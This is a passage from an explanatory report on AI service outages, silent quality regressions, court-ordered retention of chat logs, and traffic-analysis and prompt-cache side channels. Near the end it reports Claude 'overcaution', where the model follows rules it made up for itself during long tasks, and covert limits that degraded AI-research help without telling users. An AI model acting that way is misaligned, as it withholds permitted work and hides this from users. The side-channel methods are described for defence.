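With two providers, the first term gives 4.4 hours a year and the second about 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, 21 times the figure for independent failures.

| Providers | All down, if independent | All down, if a tenth of downtime is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours a year | 44 hours a year |
| 2 | 13 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 4.4 hours |

A second provider is still well worth having because it removes about nine-tenths of the downtime. But a third that depends on the same supplier removes only about 11 more minutes. Even a shared cause that accounts for just 0.5% of each provider's downtime roughly doubles the time when both are down, from 13 minutes to 26.

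A less reliable backup can therefore be the better choice if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the company keeps an open-weights model on a server in its own office that is down 2% of the time, four times as much as a commercial provider. If its failures are independent of the main provider's, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. The office server would not have depended on Memphis or Cloudflare. It would probably run a weaker model, and self-hosted machines can share software flaws, but the failures those flaws cause won't necessarily coincide with a central provider's outages.

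### Several companies in a few buildings

One reason AI services can fail together is that they may share a data center. AI companies need very large numbers of chips and a lot of power, so they put the chips in a few huge sites, and competing companies may rent from the same supplier. A fire or power failure at one site can then affect several services, even if they share no software.

Attacks and accidents can shut down a whole data centre. In March 2026, objects struck an Amazon Web Services data centre in the Middle East and started a fire, and the site lost all power, according to Improve the News (2026). The outlet also blamed the incident for an outage of Claude, but that link is unconfirmed.

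An operator that loses a building can keep serving its models by moving requests elsewhere, if it has enough spare chips there. But at the price in SpaceX's prospectus, keeping an idle duplicate of the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX would cost another $15 billion a year. An operator with fewer spares may have to restore some models before others or turn away some requests.

A volunteer network's machines are in many buildings by default, but many of them can still go offline together if they share an internet provider that fails.

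### Switching providers automatically

A company can prepare for an outage with fallback routing, which sends a request to another provider when the first one fails. The company's applications send every request to a program, usually called a gateway, which forwards it to the preferred provider. If that provider returns an error or takes too long, the gateway converts the request to the next provider's format and sends it there.

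Ticong warns that switching to a second provider works only if engineers have set it up beforehand. An application tied to one provider's API cannot switch by itself, and a coding tool may stay unavailable until someone reroutes it. Ticong suggests testing the backup by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. Long conversations are a particular problem because the second provider has no attention cache for them and must process the full text again.

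The gateway is also a new shared component, and if it fails, every request fails. In the example with two providers and a tenth of their downtime shared, a gateway that is down 0.1% of the time adds almost 9 hours of outage a year, for a total of about 13, compared with 44 with one provider. But if the gateway is down for more than about 39 hours a year, the company would be better off connecting directly to a single provider. Running several copies of the gateway helps, as long as a faulty update does not reach all of them at once.

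The gateway also creates a security risk, because it holds an access key for every provider and can read every prompt and answer that passes through it. If an outside firm runs it, that firm is another place where the company's data could leak. An attacker who breaks in can use the keys at the company's expense or copy the text. In March 2026 there were reports that attackers had published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway package, with code that stole passwords and keys from machines that installed it. A company can reduce these risks by giving each key a spending cap and checking new versions of the gateway software before installing them.

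Fallback routing can also cause one provider's outage to spread to another. If thousands of companies share the same main provider and the same backup, an outage at the first sends all their traffic to the second within seconds, much faster than people could switch by hand, and the second may then fail too. Companies can reduce this risk by reserving capacity at the backup, or by sending it only urgent work and letting the rest wait.

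## Three bugs that made Claude's answers worse without an outage

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models kept running, but some of their answers were worse than usual. Users got no error message, so fallback routing would have stayed with Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers to three overlapping bugs. All three were in the software and settings around the models, not in the weights.

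| Bug | Models | Began | Engineers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | from 4 September |
| Faulty setting on one type of chip | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

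### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can handle at once. Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of a million tokens and had configured some servers for it. From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context configuration handled short requests badly.

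At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had handled the first one. This lets a server reuse its attention cache, but it also concentrates the harm from a routing mistake on fewer users. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each and 0.8% go to the wrong server. If the router chose a server separately for each request, about 55% of users would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one or two. If each user stayed with the first server, the bug would affect only about eight users, but all 100 requests from each.

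About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That is less surprising than it looks. If each conversation has a probability *p* of starting on the wrong server, a user who starts *m* conversations meets the bug at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If 0.8% of conversations are affected, the chance of having at least one reaches about 30% after 45 conversations, which a regular user could easily start in a month. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, it reaches about 30% after two.

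### Stray characters and a version number

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. On 25 August engineers applied a faulty setting to the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in the context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

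In its first public notice about Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of degraded quality and attributed it to an update to the inference stack, the software that runs the model. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found this notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic had stressed that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The version number identifies only the weights, so it stayed the same when the software update lowered quality.

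### The compiler fault and the workaround that hid it

The compiler fault could make Claude's software overlook the most probable token. To pick a token, the software ranks the candidates by probability and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Claude is too large for a single TPU, so this ranking has to combine results from many chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate version of "top-k", which finds the highest values in a list. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter.

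Anthropic had already run into rounding problems at this stage. Its models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which is accurate to only two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that handles lists of numbers is built for 32-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about seven. So the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into chip instructions, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster.

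Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. In bf16 both round to about 0.4004, so a 16-bit step may choose either, while a 32-bit step chooses the first. When steps ranked different tokens first, the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

In December 2024 engineers noticed the missing token at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the rounding mismatch and, believing this fixed the cause, removed the workaround. For eight months the workaround had hidden a separate bug in the approximate top-k, which made it return completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes.

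Even then the fault was hard to reproduce, because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers switched to an exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision.

Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. That rules out a deliberate policy, but not a bug that depends on load. Chips process requests in groups called batches, whose size usually varies with traffic, so a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes may be more common at busy times. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes a problem of this kind at a Chinese developer whose GLM-5 models produced garbled text, repetition and rare characters under heavy load.

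### The same model from Amazon and Google

Customers can also use Claude through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, about a ninetieth of the worst hourly figure, and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect either platform. A company using Sonnet 4 through Amazon would probably have noticed nothing, while one using it directly from Anthropic might have had a week of worse answers.

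Anthropic does not explain the gap in routing errors. Separate platforms can keep a fault from spreading, but they can also delay its repair. The rollout of the routing fix to Bedrock was still in progress when Anthropic published its postmortem on 17 September, 13 days after engineers first deployed the fix.

Using several kinds of hardware helps when a supplier fails, but engineers then have more versions to keep equivalent. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the drawbacks for development speed and customers.

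### Why detection took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. It deployed the first routing fix 30 days after the error began. The network fault of March 2026, by contrast, caused visible errors, and Anthropic restored normal service nine and a half hours after its first notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that silent changes to a model take between a day and several weeks to detect, because they do not trigger alarms that count errors.

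Anthropic did test its changes, with benchmarks, spot checks and small canary releases. These tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Test scores also vary by chance. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tests, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 50 tests and a pass rate of one half, the margin of error is nearly 14 percentage points. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives almost the same figure for a tracker that runs 50 coding tests a day. With 1,400 tests, the tracker can detect a change of 2.3 points. If each test is a single request, a bug that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points. Reducing the margin of error to 0.8 points would take about 15,000 tests.

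The complaints were also hard to interpret because each bug had its own symptoms and affected different models at different rates, so together they looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because the change seemed routine.

Mike Hearn, in a Hacker News comment quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A test comparing the approximate top-k with an exact one could have found the compiler fault without measuring answer quality. But it would have had to cover many batch sizes, and the fault could still have disappeared under test conditions.

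### Privacy against repair

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when staff can read conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback. These controls protect users, such as a lawyer who pastes in a client's contract, but they also made it harder for engineers to find bad answers. A complaint that Claude "got worse this week" doesn't help an engineer much without the prompt and the answer.

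When users complained about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI relied on conversations that users volunteered to report. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an improved feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced the answer. The team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. It found slight problems on some older hardware and removed that hardware. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It did not find one large fault that explained the complaints. Part of the decline seemed to come from long conversations that Codex had to summarise repeatedly to make room for new text.

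Voluntary reports give engineers the evidence they need without letting them read other conversations. But people doing confidential work are probably the least likely to send reports, and users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

Better monitoring could have caught two of the three bugs with little loss of privacy. To detect the routing error, Anthropic needed only the length of each request and the type of server that handled it. A program can search for unexpected Thai characters without showing the answer to an engineer. Anthropic has since added tests for such characters to its deployment process, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The compiler fault is harder to detect because a plausible but slightly worse answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

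### Bugs, product changes and hidden limits in 2026

Claude Code had another long decline in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, this time in the product built around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make responses faster. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions began clearing it on every turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for its earlier choices. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
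- On 16 April a new instruction told Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. A broader evaluation later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The models' weights and the API were unaffected. As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Many staff were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to find. Anthropic credited users' reports with finding the faults. Fortune (2026) reported that some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

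In June 2026 Anthropic made some answers worse on purpose. The system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model and its safeguards, said the company would limit the model's effectiveness on requests for help developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Users would not see the safeguards, which could work by altering the prompt or the model's internal calculations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon backed down after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage".

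In November 2026, after the policy had ended, users again accused Claude of sabotaging AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when serving the model, though it had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the spokesperson attributed some other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during a long task. A user who gets a bad answer usually can't tell whether the cause is a bug, an overcautious model or a hidden restriction.

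### What users could check

A user can save a set of prompts, run them regularly and compare the answers. In late August 2025, a company with access to both Anthropic's API and Bedrock could also have sent the same prompts to each. With enough prompts, a consistent gap between the two sets of answers would have suggested that the serving system was the cause, rather than the company's own work.

Claude Code users have better records because the program saves session files. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of these files, containing 234,760 tool calls, during the 2026 decline. Laurenzo found that Claude had started editing code sooner instead of researching the problem first. The symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Users can show from such records that a model's behaviour has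 changed, but the cause may be in a router or compiler that only the operator can inspect.

Many providers let customers choose a fixed version of a model, but customers have no practical way to check that it stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used a statistical test of token probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weights models hosted by outside companies. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, but the result suggests that choosing an open-weights model doesn't guarantee consistency if another company runs it.

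### Keeping a fixed copy

With ordinary software, a company can choose a version of a component, test it and decide when to upgrade. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosted models don't allow this because they can change without a new version number, and proposes that customers test updates themselves. Customers can test an update only if they know about it, and they may not be able to refuse it.

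A firm that hosts its own model can decline updates and keep the weights, serving program, compiler and settings unchanged. It can also test each update on saved prompts and return to the old version if the answers get worse. Its engineers can rerun a failed request on the same machine and read its full text without sending it to an outside company. The rerun may still give a slightly different answer, because other requests in the same batch can affect the arithmetic.

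But a fixed copy keeps its faults too. Suppose a firm runs 400 sessions a month and a bug affects 0.25% of them. The firm would see the bug about once a month and might well dismiss it as a random mistake. OpenAI could compare more than 100 reports a day and assign a team to investigate. The firm also misses the improvements in newer models until it upgrades. And it cannot keep a copy of Claude, because Anthropic does not publish the weights.

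A firm that prefers a central service can still use a fixed copy as a control by regularly running the same test prompts on both. If only the central service's scores fall by more than chance would explain, the provider has probably changed something. If both fall, the firm should check its own tests first.

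## What a central service stores, and what its encrypted traffic reveals

A central operator can use stored conversations to trace a fault, but other people may want to read them too. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, as possible evidence in a lawsuit those users were not part of. A conversation can also leak before anyone stores it. An eavesdropper can often guess its topic from the encrypted traffic, and another customer of the same service can sometimes confirm a guess about someone's prompt from how fast the service replies.

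### An order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI models, and other publishers later joined. They argued that ChatGPT reproduced their work so fully that people read it there instead of paying for the original. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, the publishers said that deleted chats might show users doing this. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang suggested that users who had heard about the lawsuit might delete chats to hide what they had done. Wang refused at that point to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked why it could not separate and anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete.

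OpenAI normally erases chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, until the court decided otherwise (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The law firm Duane Morris notes that the order covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to erase. Three days later, Wang rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider.

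The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most companies that used the API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. OpenAI may hold Enterprise chats on its servers, and they were exempt only because the court left them out, so another court could decide differently. The exemption for zero data retention is the most secure, because an order to preserve logs has no effect where there are no logs. This is one reason for designs such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which keep no logs for any user.

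OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that nothing in the court record justified such a broad demand. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

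If that inference is right, deletion could bias the evidence. For example, if users deleted half of the chats that reproduce news articles but only a tenth of all others, the rate of copying in the surviving chats would be about 56% of the true rate. But the publishers had no figures for how often either kind of chat is deleted. To find out, the court had OpenAI keep the deleted chats of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the case.

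OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and a court order confirmed this on 9 October. The chats it had already saved remained available to the case, and it still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged, as Willison (2025) noted. Later in October, OpenAI said it was still holding some user data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

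### A sample of 20 million logs

The publishers also wanted to examine chats. OpenAI offered 20 million chat logs, and the Times asked for 120 million. OpenAI estimated that preparing the smaller set would take about 12 weeks and the larger one 36, because staff had to retrieve the data from an offline system. It cited a computer scientist who considered 20 million a statistically valid sample. The Times replied that it needed to show systematic copying and changes over time, according to The Decoder.

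Which side was right depends on how rare the copying is. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one chat in 10,000, the smaller sample would contain about 2,000 examples, which is plenty. If it did so in one chat in a million, the sample would contain only about 20. Over two years, that is less than one a month, too few to show a trend, while 120 million logs would contain about five a month.

The publishers accepted a sample of 20 million chats, but OpenAI then proposed to search it and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang ordered the company on 7 November 2025 to produce the whole sample and refused in December to reconsider. Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review (2026).

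Chats unrelated to the publishers can still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. For example, to judge how much of ChatGPT's use involves news articles, a court needs to see the other uses too. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient for users' privacy: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the parties could do with the evidence.

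The small size of the sample protects occasional users much better than regular ones. Suppose the full collection held 20 billion logs, so that the sample took one in a thousand. A user with one log would have a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample, while a user with 1,000 logs would have a 63% chance. Regular users therefore depend on having identifying details removed, which is difficult when the text itself identifies someone. For example, a lawyer may paste in a contract that names a client, and its terms may identify the client even after the name is removed.

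Redacting too much from chat logs can make them useless as evidence. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports the publishers' complaint that OpenAI's redactions had made the sample unusable. The publishers also alleged that OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own research before the Times sued. If so, its warnings about the effort and privacy risk of producing logs would be less convincing. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to penalise OpenAI for allegedly withholding and destroying evidence, and that the company did not immediately respond to the reporters.

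By then Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

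### One store with many people's data

OpenAI warned the court that keeping chats for longer, especially deleted ones, would increase the risk from a data breach. The order was in force for 136 days. If users deleted chats at a steady rate, the store of deleted chats would have grown from at most 30 days' worth to 166, about five and a half times as much. OpenAI kept this data in a separate system that few people were authorised to use, but an attacker who got in would have found chats that users had chosen to delete.

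Outsiders other than courts and attackers may also see stored chats. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users proposed a class action alleging that staff at outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In another privacy case, OpenAI argued that it had told users in its terms that it might disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

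If firms host their own models, a break-in at one exposes only that firm's data. This limits the worst case, but it doesn't necessarily make the average firm safer. If a central operator has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes every customer, and each self-hosting firm has a 5% chance of its own breach, a firm that hosts its own model is five times as likely to have its data exposed as one that uses the central service. But a store of millions of people's conversations is worth far more effort to an attacker than one firm's server.

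A firm that hosts its own model may also have to preserve its logs if it is involved in a lawsuit. But the firm would receive the demand itself and could contest it, whereas ChatGPT's users depended on OpenAI to object for them.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the words that travel between a user and a server, but an observer can still see how large each message is and when it passes. This matters for AI services because most of them stream the answer, sending each token, or a few at a time, as soon as the model has produced it. The standard encryption for websites, TLS, adds only a fixed amount to each message:

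size of encrypted message = size of text + constant

A nine-letter token makes a longer encrypted message than a three-letter one. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could reconstruct parts of an answer from the sequence of token lengths, using a language model to propose sentences that fit.

Whisper Leak, an attack that two Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, has the easier goal of detecting whether a conversation is about one particular topic. The attacker only needs to be able to see the traffic, as could an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

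McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They added random extra spaces to make each request different, so that caches would not distort the timing. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering traffic and tested them on 20 versions of the question kept out of the training data.

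An attack's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations on the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or's main score combines precision at all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100% and a random one about 50%. The paper's text reports that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows only 13 at 98% or more, and 17 above 97%.

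They also estimated precision for an attacker who searches for one conversation on the topic among 10,000 others. These are some of the results, from before the providers' fixes:

| Model and host | Score | Tokens per message | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 99.9% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
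| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 6 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 17.7 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 71.2% | 2.2 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the estimated precision was 100% at 20% recall, which means an attacker would identify one in five of the target conversations with no false alarms.

### How far to trust the 100%

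The 100% figures are less certain than they look. If *r* is the recall and *f* the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, precision in this scenario is

*r* ÷ (*r* + 10,000 × *f*)

A single false alarm among about 2,343 ordinary questions, a fifth of 11,716, would produce the fall from 100% to 10.5% for GPT-4.1 mini. So "100%" probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms on roughly 2,300 questions, which is too few to measure how many it would raise on 10,000. By a standard statistical rule, no false alarms in 2,343 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ 2,343, or 0.13%. At that rate and 20% recall, precision would be only about 1.5%.

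McDonald and Bar Or caution that these figures are projections from limited test data. Their experiment is good evidence that encrypted traffic reveals the topic, but much weaker evidence that a government could search a whole country's traffic without an unmanageable number of false alarms. It also tested only one topic, and used single questions rather than long conversations.

A real attacker could do better in some ways. The attack kept improving as McDonald and Bar Or collected more data, up to 121,111 conversations with one model. An attacker could also watch the same person for longer. At 20% recall, someone who asks about the topic on five occasions has a 67% chance of triggering at least one alarm, if the occasions are independent.

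### The providers' fixes

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text of varying length to each streamed message, so the message's size no longer reveals the token's length. Mistral does much the same, according to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025).

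In a test on Microsoft's copy of GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft still considers the remaining risk too small to matter in practice. Claude 3 Haiku's results in the table may explain why. The attack scored 91.2% on that model, yet almost 99% of the attacker's alarms at 20% recall would have been false. A modest drop in the score can make an attack useless for finding a rare topic, at least until someone builds a better classifier.

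Providers can also send tokens in batches. Groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or tested. For reasons they could not explain, the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but doubled or tripled the traffic. Users who are willing to wait can turn streaming off where the service allows it. An eavesdropper then sees only the answer's total length and how long it took.

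Padding hides sizes but not timing, and exposed timing may be a bigger problem for AI agents. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. From the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, a classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Without size information, it still succeeded 54% to 59% of the time, because each kind of task has its own pattern of requests and pauses. With traffic from only one of the agents, it succeeded 66.5% to 78% of the time.

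Pouryousef and colleagues also collected 60,000 ordinary exchanges with ten open-weights models. Their classifier correctly identified the model in 97.7% of cases. Using only the answer's traffic, it identified which of six categories the prompt belonged to in 67% of cases (their abstract gives 76.7%), compared with 17% by chance. These conditions favour an attacker, because they trained and tested the classifier on traffic from the same system. When they reworded the prompts, accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93% to 70%.

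### Fast replies from a shared cache

An attacker needs only an account with the same provider to attack a shared cache, while an eavesdropper has to be on the route between user and server. When an operator reuses a stored attention cache, the reply starts sooner. In a test reported in *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026), a model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token after an opening of 2,119 tokens, and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache. If all customers share one cache, a fast reply to text that the attacker has never sent before suggests that someone else has recently sent it.

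To read an unknown prompt this way, the attacker must guess it piece by piece. The serving program vLLM stores its cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a guess must get all 16 right before the reply speeds up. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possibilities per block. But many companies' prompts follow a fixed template, and an attacker who knows the template only has to guess the part that changes. An eight-digit account number has at most 100 million possibilities, and checking a particular number takes a single request. If a law firm starts every request with the same instructions and then the client's name, a rival could check a list of names to see which clients the firm is working for.

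Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers repeated this 250 times and compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At OpenAI this was a model that converts text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared its cache only within each customer's organisation.

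Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct other people's prompts in practice because they could not reliably detect when a guess matched one more token. Repeating a guess doesn't help, since the first attempt puts the attacker's own text in the cache. They thought that prompts based on known templates might be easier to attack. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported their findings.

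### Separate caches for each customer

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. Serving programs find cached text by a short fingerprint of it. If the program mixes a different secret value for each customer into the fingerprint, two customers who send the same text get different fingerprints, so neither can use or detect the other's cache.

This works only if the provider knows who the customers are. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept the caches of different accounts apart. It then tested them through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes many users' requests to providers under its own account, so the providers treated all these users as one customer. At Groq, every test with a second user found the first user's text in the cache, and its replies included the number of cached tokens, so an attacker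 would not have needed to measure response times. Response times showed sharing at Fireworks too, while OpenAI reported cached text in 4.8% of tests. The sharing stopped when users gave OpenRouter their own keys for each provider, so a company that uses such a gateway to protect against outages should do the same.

Separate caches can slow a service down. A chatbot may put the same instructions before every user's message, and with separate caches the servers must process them again for each user. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that isolating caches made the typical wait for the first token about 45% longer on a model with 14 billion weights at moderate load. Gu and colleagues had expected little loss, because different users rarely send long identical openings. Addagada suggests separating the caches only from the point where private text begins. With 2,000 tokens of shared instructions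 and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved by a shared cache, but has not yet measured it on a working system.

Yan and Zhang propose another approach, in which customers keep sharing the cache but the service sometimes hides the speed-up. Their software counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. Above a certain number, it delays replies so that cached text seems as slow as new text, though the processors still skip the repeated work. This stops an attacker who needs thousands of guesses, but it would probably miss someone who checks a single account number, because the first few requests are not delayed.

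### What changes when a firm hosts the model

A firm that runs its own model can avoid sharing logs or caches with strangers, but its encrypted traffic still leaks information if people reach the model over a network.

| Exposure | Central service | Firm's own server | Model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs held by an outside company | Yes, unless it keeps none | No | No |
| Orders to preserve logs | In the operator's lawsuits as well as the firm's own | Mainly in the firm's own lawsuits | Mainly in the user's own lawsuits |
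| Cache shared with strangers | Yes, unless the provider separates customers | No, but colleagues may share one | No |
| Size and timing of streamed messages | Yes | Yes | No |

Pouryousef and colleagues ran their ten models on their own server, so their results show that owning the hardware doesn't hide the traffic pattern. Fewer people can observe the traffic inside an office, but when an employee connects from home or a hotel, the local internet provider can record the same sizes and times as it could for ChatGPT. OpenAI added padding for all its customers, whereas a self-hosting firm has to add padding or turn off streaming itself. Employees who share a cache could also use it to check each other's prompts, which matters if some of them handle cases that others must not know about.

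A model on the user's own computer sends no messages for an eavesdropper to measure, but other programs on the machine may still be a risk. *Detokenization Leaks*, a paper from September 2026, is about reconstructing a local model's output from cache traces.

Swarm inference sends more data over networks than any of these arrangements, because every token passes between several computers. Each token's activations are normally the same size, so message size should not reveal word length. An eavesdropper could still count the tokens and time them, and the owners of the computers in the chain may be able to recover the prompt from the activations.

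## Petals, a model run on volunteers' computers

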